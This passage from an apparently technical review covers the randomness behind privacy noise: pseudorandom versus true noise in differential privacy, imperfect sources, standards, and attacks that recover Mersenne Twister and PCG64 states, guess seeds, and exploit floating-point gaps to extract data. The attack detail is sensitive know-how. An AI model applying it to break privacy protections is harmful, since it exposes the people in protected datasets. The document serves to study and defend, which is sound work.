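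≤ e^ε · (Pr[A(M_G(D′)) = 1] + a) + δ + a.

Switching from pseudorandom to true noise adds a to the bound. We then apply the privacy guarantee for true noise. Switching back adds another a, multiplied by e^ε. M_G therefore satisfies the same guarantee against efficient attackers, with δ replaced by at most δ + (1 + e^ε)a.

In the DP-SGD example from Abadi and colleagues, ε was 1.26 and δ was 0.00001, so 1 + e^ε is about 4.5. If the attacker can do no better than try 2⁸⁰ values of a 128-bit seed, the advantage a is 2⁻⁴⁸ and the bound on δ grows by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, less than two parts in a billion. With a 32-bit seed, an attacker who tries 4.3 million values has an advantage of 0.001, and the bound rises to about 0.0045, about 450 times the intended value.

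The amount of noise also affects a. AES in counter mode never repeats a 128-bit block under one key, whereas truly random blocks occasionally would. Over the 90 terabytes that the US Census Bureau expected to use, this difference would give a test an advantage of about 2⁻⁴⁴ if a single key produced all the noise. This advantage is negligible, and changing keys makes it smaller.

In *Computational Differential Privacy* (2009), Mironov, Pandey and colleagues formalised this weaker guarantee with two main definitions. The first requires the ordinary inequality to hold only for efficient attackers, with a negligible δ. The second requires that some truly differentially private computation exists whose output no efficient attacker can distinguish from that of the computation actually used. Pseudorandom noise satisfies the second definition immediately, because the same computation with true randomness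 meets this requirement. The truly random version does not have to be run, or even be practical to run. Mironov and colleagues proved that the second definition implies the first, and left open whether the reverse holds.

They also explained why the guarantee needs δ to be greater than zero. An efficient attacker can check whether the output equals one particular value. If the inequality held with δ = 0 for all such checks, it would hold for every output, and the computation would be private against unlimited attackers too. Pseudorandom noise generally cannot achieve that. For a table of 1,000 noisy counts, a 128-bit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible noise patterns, so some published tables could arise from one dataset but never from its neighbour.

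Assuming that the attacker has limited computing power can also allow more accurate statistics. Suppose two organisations each hold one yes-or-no fact about the same n people and want to estimate how the facts correlate. Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* that privacy against an attacker with unlimited computing power requires an error that grows roughly as √n, while cryptographic protocols keep the error constant. For a million people, √n is 1,000. They proved that closing this gap requires public-key cryptography, which rests on a stronger assumption than pseudorandom noise does.

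Experiments agree with the theory, as far as they go. Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues ran the noisy count a million times on each of two neighbouring datasets, once with bits from a quantum generator and once with bits from OpenSSL's secure generator. The measured privacy losses fitted the theoretical curve equally well. Three of the four authors are affiliated with the company that makes the quantum device, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result. However, a million samples are far too few to detect an advantage near 2⁻⁴⁸, and no attacker tried to predict the noise.

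### What the argument means for smoothing

With truly random Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure returns too large a radius with probability at most 0.001. If the classifier and input are fixed before the seed is drawn, a test can use the bits it receives to make 100,000 noisy copies of the input, compute the radius, and output 1 if it is too large.

The test needs the classifier's exact vote share, which nobody can compute in practice. But the vote share is a fixed number, and the definition of a generator in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) covers tests with such facts built in. The failure rate with a secure generator is therefore at most 0.001 + a.

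The argument gives no such bound for PCG64, because its output is not secure against tests designed to exploit its arithmetic. But using PCG64 would make a certificate wrong only if the classifier's votes depended on that arithmetic, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a classifier. This reasoning does not extend to differential privacy, where the attacker chooses the test.

### Where the argument fails

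The bound averages over uniformly random, secret seeds. If an attacker can guess the seed, a may be close to 1. According to *Local Differential Privacy for Physical Sensor Data and Sparse Recovery* (2017), a party that holds the seed can regenerate the original data from the private output.

Feldman and Talwar's scheme avoids this weakness. A phone draws random seeds, expands each into a possible noisy report, and accepts one with a probability that depends on how likely the person's real data is to produce that report. It then sends the accepted seed to the server openly. The data affects only which seed the phone sends, and many seeds are plausible for any data. If the generator passes the relevant tests to within β, ε rises by at most 2e^ε·β. Even if the generator is useless, ε at most doubles. Most noise-based defences instead add noise to a secret value, so they need a secret seed.

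The smoothing bound also assumes that the input is fixed before the seed is chosen. An attacker who knows the 100,000 noise patterns can search for an input on which those patterns make the vote come out wrong. True randomness has the same weakness if it is public in advance. For example, the digits in the RAND Corporation's 1955 book of a million random digits came from a physical device, but anyone with a copy can look up the next digit.

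The argument also fails when someone has tampered with the randomness, because the definition covers only attackers without inside knowledge. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that NIST once recommended, had constants that could let whoever chose them predict its output. Sun and He's altered Gaussian noise is another example.

The last exception is an attacker with unlimited computing power. An s-bit seed yields at most 2ˢ noise sequences, so this attacker can list them all, subtract each from the published figures and compare the result with known facts. A large table gives the attacker far more to compare than a single noisy count does. Laplace noise with scale 10 has about 5.8 bits of entropy per count, so roughly 45 cells whose true count the attacker knows to be zero would usually single out one 256-bit seed. The attacker could then use that seed to remove the noise from every other cell whose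 noise it generated.

Only true randomness can rule this out, and the defence would need fresh random bits for all of its noise. If a quantum device only seeds a pseudorandom generator, the guarantee still depends on that generator being secure.

### Data that stays public for decades

The United States keeps individual census records confidential for 72 years, so the noise in the 2020 tables has to protect those records until 2092. Anyone can save the tables today and attack them with whatever methods exist later. Garfinkel and Leclerc, who worked on the system at the Census Bureau, assumed an attacker with unbounded mathematical skill and computing power who could not break AES-256. Taken literally, the two assumptions conflict, but in practice they mean relying only on the security of the cipher.

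Exhaustive search is a minor threat to a generator with a 256-bit seed. A machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second for 72 years would test about 2⁹¹, a negligible share of the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds. A large quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would reduce the work to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still out of reach. With a 128-bit seed, the same attack would take only about 2⁶⁴ steps, so long-lived releases should use 256-bit seeds.

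The more serious risk is a mathematical weakness in the cipher. A break in AES would also expose the bureau's stored records, but only to an attacker who had stolen the encrypted copies, while the noisy tables are available to everyone. The same concern applies to a model trained with DP-SGD once anyone can download its parameters.

For a single important release, true noise may be practical. Garfinkel and Leclerc mention a quantum card that produces 350 megabits a second. At that rate, one card would need about 24 days to generate 90 terabytes. The bureau instead planned to use an AES generator, seeded with a mixture of bits from Linux and from Intel's hardware.

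True random noise would remove a small uncertainty but leave several larger ones. The bureau had to publish some figures exactly, including state populations, which already weakened the formal guarantee. The choice of ε also determines how much an attacker learns, even if the cipher is never broken. For most machine-learning systems, a secure generator with a secret 256-bit seed is enough. True randomness makes sense as a precaution when a release will be public for decades, the data will still be sensitive, and the amount of noise needed is manageable.

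### When the physical source is imperfect

An unconditional guarantee assumes perfectly random bits, which no real device can reliably supply. Pivoluska and Plesch (2015), in *Device Independent Random Number Generation*, argue that fairly high entropy is the most that can reasonably be guaranteed, even from a quantum generator.

Theorists often model an imperfect device as a Santha–Vazirani source, in which each bit is 0 with a probability between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2, whatever the earlier bits were. With γ = 0.1, the range is 0.45 to 0.55. Von Neumann's pairing method assumes a constant bias, but the bias of a Santha–Vazirani source can change with every bit and depend on all the earlier bits, as if an adversary were adjusting the device.

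No fixed procedure can turn such a source into even one bit with a smaller guaranteed bias. If a function maps n bits to one bit and outputs 0 and 1 equally often on uniform input, a Santha–Vazirani source can give each string that maps to 1 a probability of (1 + γ)/2ⁿ and every other string a probability of (1 − γ)/2ⁿ. The function then outputs 1 with probability (1 + γ)/2. For example, XORing three bits that each have a bias of 0.05 leaves the full bias if the third bit leans towards 0 or 1 depending on the first two.

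This makes secure encryption impossible. Suppose a sender hides a one-bit message by XORing it with a key bit that is 0 with probability 0.55. An eavesdropper can then guess the message correctly 55 per cent of the time, a huge advantage by cryptographic standards. More elaborate ciphers have the same problem. For the recipient to be able to decrypt, the keys that turn "yes" into a given ciphertext must differ from those that turn "no" into it, and the source can favour one group of keys over the other. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Chung, 2024) extended this kind of impossibility to schemes that split a secret into two shares and must stay secure when parts of the shares leak.

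Authentication can still be secure, because a forger has to guess a whole string. With γ = 0.1, the most likely value of a 128-bit key has probability at most 0.55¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹¹⁰.

Unlike encryption, differential privacy tolerates a small leak by design. *Differential Privacy with Imperfect Randomness* (Dodis, López-Alt and colleagues, 2012) proved that Santha–Vazirani sources can suffice for it, but not if the program only adds noise to the true answer. To publish a count of 10,006, such a program must add 6 if the true count is 10,000 and 5 if it is 10,001. Different random strings produce these two noise values, so the source can be biased towards one set of strings, making 10,006 at least 1 + γ times as likely under one count as under the other. With γ = 0.1, ε cannot fall below about 0.095 however much noise the program adds.

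The solution begins by rounding the noisy answer to the nearest multiple of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, that means the nearest ten. If the noise is 2, the two datasets give 10,002 and 10,003, which both round to 10,000. If the noise is 4.5, they give 10,004.5 and 10,005.5, which round to 10,000 and 10,010. The same random string gives the same published number for both datasets about 90 per cent of the time, so bias in the source can reveal much less about which dataset was used. The program must also assign random strings to outputs so that the strings leading to any one output are close together in numerical order. Otherwise, bias in the first few bits could be enough to distinguish the two datasets.

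This robustness requires much more noise. With γ = 0.1, and with the other constant in the proof at its most favourable value, guaranteeing an ε of 0.5 requires running the program as if ε were about 0.0125, which raises the noise scale for a count from 2 to 80. The bound may overstate the noise needed, but few data users would accept that much extra noise if they could improve the random bits instead.

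Imperfect sources can usually still yield nearly perfect bits, because the impossibility result applies to fixed procedures working on a single source. Adding a short, independent random seed is enough, and the random matrix in Toeplitz hashing is such a seed. Two independent imperfect sources also work. Pivoluska and Plesch describe multiplying the two sources' bits in pairs and XORing the products to obtain one nearly unbiased bit.

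Defects that are not tailored to the program do less damage. Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues altered the bits from their quantum generator at regular intervals and repeated the noisy count. Their tests reliably detected the changes once they affected about one bit in every 8 to 16. Forcing one bit in every four to 0 pushed the measured privacy loss over the limit, while forcing it to 1 distorted the noise just as visibly but kept the loss within the limit. Repeating the count a million times would not necessarily expose a bias that an adversary had tailored to the program.

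### What the standards require

NIST divides its requirements among three documents. SP 800-90A covers deterministic generators, and its 2015 revision approves three designs, two based on hash functions and one on a block cipher such as AES. The seed must have at least as many bits of entropy as the intended security strength, which can be up to 256 bits. The generator updates its state after every request, which provides backtracking resistance. If its state is exposed, it recovers when it receives fresh entropy. The AES design can serve up to 2⁴⁸ requests of 2¹⁹ bits each before it needs a new seed, a total of about 200,000 times the census requirement.

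SP 800-90B, from 2018, covers entropy sources and measures them by min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely value. The developer explains where the unpredictability comes from and supplies at least a million raw samples. Unless the samples qualify as independent and identically distributed, evaluators calculate ten estimates of the min-entropy and accept the lowest, or the developer's own estimate if it is lower. They also restart the device 1,000 times to check whether its output tends to begin the same way.

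The source must then monitor its own output while in use. One required check counts identical samples in a row. For a source rated at one bit of entropy per sample, this check raises an alarm after 21 if the designer accepts a false-alarm probability of 2⁻²⁰.

SP 800-90C, the 2025 recommendation on combining the two parts, classifies designs by their access to entropy. Some generators receive one seed from outside and can never reseed, while others have their own entropy source and can recover after an exposure. The strictest class delivers almost one bit of entropy per output bit, which comes closest to what an unconditional privacy guarantee requires. One version of this class XORs the physical bits with the output of a deterministic generator, so the result is still computationally secure if the hardware fails unnoticed.

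Germany's Federal Office for Information Security defines its own classes of random number generator in AIS 20/31, revised in 2024. For physical generators it requires a stochastic model, a mathematical account of how the device produces randomness, because statistical tests alone cannot establish entropy. A PTG.2 generator must deliver at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy per bit, or meet a similar minimum for average entropy, and must detect a total failure of the source. PTG.3 adds cryptographic processing as a second safeguard. Among deterministic generators, DRG.3 keeps past output secret if the generator's internal state is exposed, and DRG.4 can also restore the secrecy of future output.

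These standards cover random bits but not the step that turns them into Gaussian or Laplace noise. Certification also does not guarantee a sound product. Garfinkel and Leclerc cite a review of hundreds of certified products that used an older standard generator. For twelve of them, the certification documents showed that the secret key was fixed in the source code.

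## How attackers recover seeds and internal states

An attacker can predict a pseudorandom generator by collecting some of its output and working backwards to the internal state, or by guessing the seed and running the generator forwards. Working backwards exploits weaknesses in the algorithm, so it can succeed even if the seed came from perfect physical randomness. The success of guessing depends on how many seeds are plausible, so it works as well against AES as against the Mersenne Twister.

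### Solving for the Mersenne Twister's state

MT19937 tempers each 32-bit state word before output, using a fixed series of four reversible shift-and-XOR operations. The last one XORs the word with a copy of itself shifted 18 places to the right. This leaves the top 18 bits unchanged, so an attacker can shift the output right 18 places and XOR the result with the output to restore the bottom 14. Undoing the other three in a similar way gives back the state word. An attacker who sees any 624 consecutive outputs can therefore recover 624 consecutive state words and use the generator's public formula to compute every later output.

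In *Attacking a random number generator* (2020), the security-testing firm Schutzwerk describes cloning the generator this way in under ten seconds on a laptop. The firm also says that several states can produce the same outputs because tempering is not one-to-one. This is wrong, because tempering multiplies the word by an invertible matrix, as Argyros and Kiayias point out in *I Forgot Your Password*. Schutzwerk's program prints the original state from before the generator's first update and the recovered state from after it, which probably explains why the two looked different.

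Programs often reveal only part of each number. A program that picks one of 16 items, for instance, may reveal only the top four bits, which are too few to reverse the tempering of a word. But every output bit is an XOR of some of the state's 19,937 bits, so each visible bit gives the attacker one linear equation. Argyros and Kiayias proved that the top bit of 19,937 consecutive outputs is enough to determine the whole state. Their solver, which eliminates one unknown at a time, could handle tens of thousands of equations in a few minutes.

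Some ranges reveal less about the generator's output than others. Argyros and Kiayias studied PHP, a language for web applications, which scales a 31-bit output to the range the programmer asks for. If the range has seven values, one of them corresponds to outputs from 920,350,134 to 1,227,133,512. Those outputs lie on both sides of 2³⁰, so an attacker who sees that value cannot be sure of even the top bit. With PHP's scaling, the solver needed between 27,000 and 33,000 equations.

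Linearity also undermines simple masking. The forum software MyBB XORed the generator's outputs with a secret number, but used the same secret for all eight characters of a password-reset code. XORing two masked values cancels the secret and leaves the XOR of two outputs, which again gives linear equations. The full attack worked only on certain server configurations.

### Recovering PCG64

PCG64 resists this method because multiplication produces carries and the state determines how far each output is rotated. Its designer, Melissa O'Neill, said that predicting it should be "challenging" but did not claim cryptographic strength. Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020) tried to predict its output in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*.

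The attack guesses some hidden bits and calculates others from them. For example, an attacker who correctly guesses a rotation can undo it to recover the XOR of the state's two halves from an output. The lowest bits of one state, together with the added constant, determine the lowest bits of the next. The sequences of states that the multiplier allows form a regular grid of points, called a lattice. Once the attacker has approximate values for several successive states, they look for the exact values by searching for the nearest lattice point. Wrong guesses lead to contradictions, so the attacker can discard them.

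If the attacker knows the constant that PCG64 adds at each step, three outputs are enough to recover its internal state. The program tries 2³⁷ guesses (about 137 billion), each taking around 50 arithmetic operations, and finishes in 20 minutes of CPU time. By default, NumPy chooses both the constant and the starting state at random. The attack then uses 64 outputs, or 512 bytes, and takes about 20,000 CPU-hours, which is less than a day on a thousand cores. O'Neill sent the team test sequences, and they returned the correct seeds the day after running their code.

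Other members of the PCG family are much weaker. Vigna's review, *The Wrap–Up on PCG Generators*, describes an attack on one with a known constant and a 128-bit state. The attack recovers the state from a few outputs, and with more outputs the calculation takes well under a second.

### The standing of Philox and ThreeFry

The counter in a counter-based generator usually starts at a known value and rises by one, so an attacker who sees the output knows both the input and the output of the scrambling step. A strong cipher's key cannot be recovered from this information, but Philox and ThreeFry use weakened ciphers. According to *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026), Philox is advertised as unsuitable for cryptography.

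Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI*, reported "practical and low-cost attacks" on both generators. They used differential methods, comparing outputs from inputs that differ in a known way to find patterns that a strong cipher would not show. They recommend cryptographically strong generators wherever a program needs randomness, because applications that seemed harmless have often turned out later to have security requirements.

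Key length also limits the security of Philox. The common version takes a key of two 32-bit numbers, so there are only 2⁶⁴ possible keys. A cluster testing a trillion keys a second would try them all in about seven months, even if the scrambling had no weakness.

### Neural networks that learn to predict

The attacks on the Mersenne Twister and PCG64 required people to analyse the algorithm, but a neural network can sometimes learn the pattern from examples. NCC Group's *Cracking random number generators using machine learning* reported about 95 per cent accuracy per bit on xorshift128, a small generator, and the company later extended the approach to MT19937. Both generators are linear, so an attacker can already predict their output exactly with ordinary algebra.

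More recent work uses transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The network trains on many sequences, then predicts the next number in a new sequence from the numbers before it. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on plain linear congruential generators. The networks learned to predict sequences whose multipliers and added constants were not in the training data, for divisors up to 2³². When the divisor was also missing from the training data, they succeeded for divisors up to 2¹⁶.

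In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks to predict the outputs of small PCG generators, with states of 14 to 22 bits. With a 16-bit state, a network trained on a single variant was almost always right after seeing 128 outputs. A network trained on several variants at once exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after 512 outputs. Even when the output of a congruential generator with a 16-bit state was truncated to its top bit, a network predicted that bit with 95 per cent accuracy by the 256th output.

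The number of outputs a network needs grows quickly with the size of the generator's state. Tao and Barkeshli found that 90 per cent accuracy takes about half the square root of the number of possible states, or 1,024 outputs for a 22-bit state. If the same rule held for NumPy's 128-bit PCG64, a network would need about 9 billion billion outputs, whereas Bouillaguet and colleagues needed 64. Networks can cope with an unknown multiplier, but this is no advantage against PCG64, whose multiplier is fixed and public.

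*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) trained networks on Mersenne Twister outputs reduced to 8, 12 or 16 bits, to imitate the generator and explore predicting it. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work. These limits apply to networks that must learn the pattern from the numbers alone. An AI system that can write and run code could use the published attacks instead.

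### Guessing the seed

To guess a seed, the attacker runs the generator from each candidate and compares the result with something the real system produced. Argyros and Kiayias note that this comparison works even if the program has truncated or hashed the numbers, because the attacker can do the same to each candidate's output. If the attacker has 42 bits to compare, a wrong seed matches with probability 2⁻⁴², so there is about one chance in a thousand that any of the wrong 32-bit seeds matches.

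At a million trials a second, testing every 32-bit seed takes about 72 minutes, and finding the right one takes 36 minutes on average. The table assumes the same speed for other kinds of seed.

| Seed | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Process number of up to 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| Clock in seconds, known to within a day | 86,400 | 0.09 seconds |
| Clock in microseconds, known to within 10 seconds | 10 million | 10 seconds |
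| Whole number from 1 to a billion | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| Any 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| Any 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| Any 128-bit number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years |

A million trials a second is a modest speed. Argyros and Kiayias put the speed of a $250 graphics card at about a billion MD5 hashes a second, and at that rate 4.3 billion simple trials would take about four seconds. An attacker can also do most of the computation in advance and store the results, which reduces the search for a 32-bit seed to as few as 65,536 calculations once the target's output is available.

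Many attackers could find the seed without searching the whole range. Programmers often fix the seed so that they can repeat an experiment, and they tend to choose numbers such as 0, 42 or 1234. If one programmer in five chose 42, an attacker who guessed 42 first would be right a fifth of the time, however large the range. Trying every whole number below a million takes one second. If the developers publish their training script, it may contain the seed. Prabhu and colleagues also found a library that uses the same fixed string as the default seed for every user.

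If the seed comes from a clock that counts microseconds, each second of uncertainty about the starting time adds a million candidate seeds, so a one-second window amounts to about 20 bits. Argyros and Kiayias narrowed the search further for web servers, which include the time to the nearest second in every reply. They sent pairs of requests until the second changed between the two replies, so they knew the microsecond count had returned to zero in that interval. This removed up to 11 of the 20 bits on average, leaving about 500 candidates.

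### Why a secure algorithm does not rescue a weak seed

If the system derives a 256-bit AES key by hashing a 32-bit seed, only 4.3 billion keys are possible. The attacker can hash each candidate seed in the same way and run AES with the resulting key, just as the defender did, without having to break AES itself.

Bouillaguet and colleagues recount that a bug in Debian Linux, discovered in 2008, left the cryptographic library OpenSSL with the process number as its only source of uncertainty, which is 16 bits at most. Attackers could then work out secret keys meant to protect encrypted connections.

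Mixing several values into a seed helps only to the extent that the attacker does not know them. To identify a visitor's session, PHP hashed 148 bits of information, including the visitor's network address, the time and a number from another generator. The attacker was the visitor and so knew the address, and the other generator took its seed from the clock and the process number. Argyros and Kiayias calculated that only about 40 of the 148 bits were uncertain, and reduced these to 27 with better timing.

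A strong seed does not make a weak algorithm secure. NumPy seeds PCG64 from the operating system's secure generator, so an attacker cannot guess the seed, but the attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues still succeeds because it works from PCG64's output.

### Attacking noise instead of raw bits

An attacker facing a noise-based defence rarely sees the generator's raw output. The system converts the bits into Gaussian or Laplace samples, adds those samples to data the attacker does not know, and often rounds the result.

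Shaping uniform numbers into Gaussian noise may offer little protection by itself. The Box–Muller transform can produce a second Gaussian sample from each pair of uniform numbers by replacing the cosine with a sine. In the earlier example, u₀ = 0.5 and u₁ = 0.125 give two samples of about 0.8326. An attacker who sees both can recover u₀ as e^(−(0.8326² + 0.8326²)/2), which is 0.5, and u₁ from the angle between them. If the samples are precise, this reveals the leading bits of the original numbers. If a Mersenne Twister generated those numbers, the equations of Argyros and Kiayias could in principle then recover its internal state.

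Rounding makes this harder. If the system publishes both samples as 0.83, u₀ could be anything from 0.498 to 0.506. That range is narrow, but it includes numbers on both sides of one half, so even the first bit is uncertain. With the Ziggurat method, several slices can produce the same value, and the method occasionally rejects a draw and takes another, so the attacker can lose track of which bits produced which sample.

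Unknown data is usually the larger obstacle. MyBB's mask cancelled out because the software XORed the same mask with more than one output. An attacker can likewise subtract two noisy answers to the same question to remove the true answer, but this leaves the difference between two Gaussian samples. That difference is not a linear function of the generator's bits. In DP-SGD, the gradients also change at every step, and someone who downloads the finished model sees only the combined effect of thousands of steps.

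Seed guessing still works after shaping and rounding, because the attacker never has to reverse them. For each candidate seed, the attacker generates the noise the defence would have used and checks whether the published numbers contain it. Suppose there are 10,000 published numbers, and the unknown data in them has ten times the standard deviation of the noise. For a wrong seed, the correlation between the candidate noise and the published numbers is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For the right seed it is about 0.1, or ten standard deviations. The highest correlation among 4.3 billion wrong seeds would be only about six standard deviations. Testing each seed requires 10,000 noise samples, so at a billion samples a second the full search would take about 12 hours.

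This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the software and the order in which it draws its samples. It also assumes that the set of possible seeds is small enough to search, as it can be when seeds come from a clock. Prabhu and colleagues describe exploiting such seeds in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. An attacker who already knows some of the true values needs far fewer numbers. With the Laplace noise from the census example, about seven cells known to be zero would usually identify a 32-bit seed.

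There is much less evidence for state recovery in this setting. Argyros and Kiayias, Bouillaguet and colleagues, and Tao and Barkeshli all start from exact output bits, sometimes truncated. None of them recovers a state from Gaussian or Laplace noise added to unknown data, and Alich and colleagues do not report doing so for Philox or ThreeFry in their abstract.

An attacker may be able to avoid the problem by finding raw output elsewhere. If a server uses one Mersenne Twister for both its privacy noise and random identifiers that users can see, an attacker may be able to recover the state from the identifiers and then compute the noise. PHP had a related weakness that could let an attacker use a session identifier to reconstruct the Mersenne Twister's seed before seeing any of the generator's output. Defenders can prevent this by giving the noise its own generator, with a secret seed unrelated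 to any other.

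## From random bits to noise: rounding faults and tampering

Rounding leaves gaps between the possible noise values, whatever the source of the bits. An attacker who knows where the gaps are can sometimes work out the true answer that the noise is meant to hide, even without guessing the seed or recovering the state.

### Two ways to shape Gaussian noise

To turn random bits into noise, software usually starts by making a number between 0 and 1. Dahiya and colleagues describe how it drops 11 bits from a 64-bit word and divides the remaining 53-bit whole number by 2⁵³.

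The Box–Muller formula given earlier takes two such numbers, u₀ and u₁. When two independent Gaussian samples are plotted as a point, every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the squared distance from the origin exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2). The formula therefore uses √(−2 ln u₀) as the distance and 2πu₁ as the angle. The smallest u₀ above zero is 2⁻⁵³, so no sample can be more than 8.57 standard deviations from zero. This limit hardly matters, because a true Gaussian sample would go beyond it only about once in 10¹⁷ draws, but the gaps between possible values cause much more trouble.

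The Ziggurat's 256 equal-area strips lie horizontally under half of the bell curve, narrow at the peak and wide at the base. In NumPy's version, the lowest eight bits of the word choose the strip, the ninth sets the sign and the rest set the position. If the position falls where the strip lies wholly under the curve, the method returns it at once. If it falls near the strip's outer end, the method draws another random number to decide whether to keep the sample or start again. A separate routine handles the tail.

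Suppose the lowest eight bits are 01100100, which is binary for 100. Strip 100, counting from the peak, is about 1.36 standard deviations wide. If the ninth bit is 0 and the remaining bits give a position 40 per cent of the way across, the sample is 0.54. Changing only the ninth bit would make it −0.54.

### Gaps in Laplace noise

To draw Laplace noise with scale λ, a program takes a random number u between 0 and 1, computes −λ ln u and gives the result a random sign. A toy computer might allow u only eight values, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, and round the noise to one decimal place. With a scale of 10, as in the earlier count, the noise could then only be 0, ±1.3, ±2.9, ±4.7, ±6.9, ±9.8, ±13.9 or ±20.8.

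Suppose this computer publishes 10,006.9, and an attacker knows that the true count is either 10,000 or 10,001. If the count were 10,000, the noise would be 6.9, which is on the list. If it were 10,001, the noise would be 5.9, which the computer can't produce, so the count must be 10,000. No two possible noise values differ by exactly 1, so the attacker can work out the count from any number this computer publishes. A quantum generator wouldn't prevent this, because it would only change how the computer picks from the same 15 values.

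Real computers have far smaller gaps. They usually store numbers as doubles, which have 53 significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, doubles are 2⁻⁵² apart (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶), and the gap becomes twice as large at each higher power of two. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that attackers can exploit even these gaps, because programs return every digit. For example, with a noise scale of 3, an output of 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² was possible only if the true answer was 1, and an output of 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² was possible only if it was 0. For scales up to 3, at least 35 per cent of outputs ruled out one of the two answers.

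Adding more noise barely helped. With a noise scale of one million, ε is one millionth, so an output should reveal almost nothing about whether the true answer is 100 or 101. Yet almost 40 per cent of outputs showed for certain which it was.

Mironov used the flaw to extract a whole database from PINQ, a system that answers queries with differential privacy. The attack first queried the number of records beginning with each possible character. Each noisy answer eliminated about 40 per cent of the wrong counts, so a given wrong count had a probability of about 0.00004 of surviving 20 answers. The attack then added another character to each prefix that occurred and repeated the queries. It recovered 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total ε below one millionth.

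Rounding can also break the guarantee before any noise is added. In Mironov's example, a program starts with a sum of 2³⁰ and subtracts 2⁻²³ about a billion times, which lowers the total by 128. If one person's data raises the starting value by 1, doubles of that size are further apart, so each subtraction is rounded away and the total stays the same. That person has then changed the final sum by 129, and noise scaled for a change of 1 is far too small.

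Rounding the noise before adding it does not close the gaps safely. If the two possible true answers differ by less than the rounding step, their outputs fall on separate grids, and every output reveals which answer produced it. Mironov's snapping mechanism instead adds the noise first, then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least the noise scale, and cuts off extreme values. With a scale of 10, it rounds to multiples of 16, so 10,006 becomes 10,000. Every dataset then has the same possible outputs, but the rounding adds up to 8 in extra error. Dodis and colleagues' defence against biased bits also rounds after adding the noise.

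### Gaussian noise and model training

*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise. Against Box–Muller and the closely related polar method, the attacker needs both samples of a pair but not the generator's state. The attacker subtracts a guessed true answer from the noisy outputs, runs the formula backwards and checks whether the result is a fraction the uniform generator could have produced. Rounding makes the result inexact, so the attack also tries up to 50 neighbouring doubles on each side.

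The Ziggurat is easier to attack because almost every sample is a whole number multiplied by one of a short list of published constants. The attacker divides by each constant and checks for a whole number. Jin and colleagues tested whether attacks could tell if a noisy count came from a true count of 0 or 1. Their attack on the Go language's Ziggurat gave an answer in at least 76 per cent of trials, and at least 99 per cent of those answers were correct. Against NumPy's polar method and PyTorch's Box–Muller, it gave an answer in 1.7 to 92.8 per cent of trials, depending on the settings, with at least 89 per cent accuracy.

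They also attacked DP-SGD in Opacus, a library for private training with PyTorch. The attacker was a server that receives noisy gradients from users' devices and knows every image in a batch except one. In the most successful test, the known images all showed the same digit, and the server had to detect whether the remaining image was a zero. It correctly detected the zero up to 92.56 per cent of the time. The values of ε ranged from 0.1 to 0.68, and even the highest should limit an attacker to about 66 per cent. The attack did no better than guessing when the batch contained a mixture of digits and the server had to detect whether one ordinary image had been replaced.

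One repair is to discard one sample of each pair. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021) also suggests adding the two samples and dividing by √2, which gives another Gaussian sample. An attacker then has one equation with two unknowns, which makes the calculation harder. Neither repair changes how computers round the final answer.

### Precision as a clue

By 2021 several privacy libraries had added defences against Mironov's attack. IBM's diffprivlib combined several random samples, while SmartNoise Core and OpenDP used high-precision arithmetic to produce noise without gaps. Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) showed in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* that all three still leaked information.

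On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0123 to a true answer of 0 gives 0.0123. If the true answer is 1, producing the same output would require noise of −0.9877, which has too many digits. The nearest available value, −0.988, gives 0.012. Adding noise to 1 always gives a multiple of 0.001, so an output of 0.0123 proves that the true answer was not 1.

Doubles behave the same way. Adding noise to 1 always gives a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but adding noise to 0 can give a value that isn't one. With Laplace noise of scale 1, about a quarter of the outputs revealed the true answer when it was 0. Desfontaines notes in *Tiny bits matter* that SmartNoise Core and OpenDP required users to switch on floating-point features with a special flag, and warned them that the option might be dangerous.

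Haney and colleagues' solution, interval refining, draws the noisy answer directly from a Laplace distribution centred on the true answer, instead of adding noise to it. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly halves it, using random bits to choose which half to keep. At each stage it calculates, with guaranteed error limits, which noisy answers the remaining interval could produce. When all of them round to the same double, it stops and returns that double. The result has the same distribution as an infinitely precise sample rounded afterwards, and rounding an answer that is already private cannot make it less private. Their Python version produced 30,000 samples a second. At that speed, sampling for the small, 26,010-parameter network that Jin and colleagues attacked would take nearly a second per training step.

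Another approach avoids fractions by adding whole-number noise to whole-number answers. Jin and colleagues found that the running times of two such programs leaked information about the size of the noise. One program repeats a random trial until it succeeds and uses the number of failures as the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer. The other, in Google's library, uses a search that takes longer to find larger, rarer values. By timing a single private sum from Google's library, an attacker could tell which of two datasets it came from 69 per cent of the time at ε = 1, and up to 99.65 per cent of the time at larger values of ε. Making every draw take the same time stopped the leak and added about 10 per cent to the total running time.

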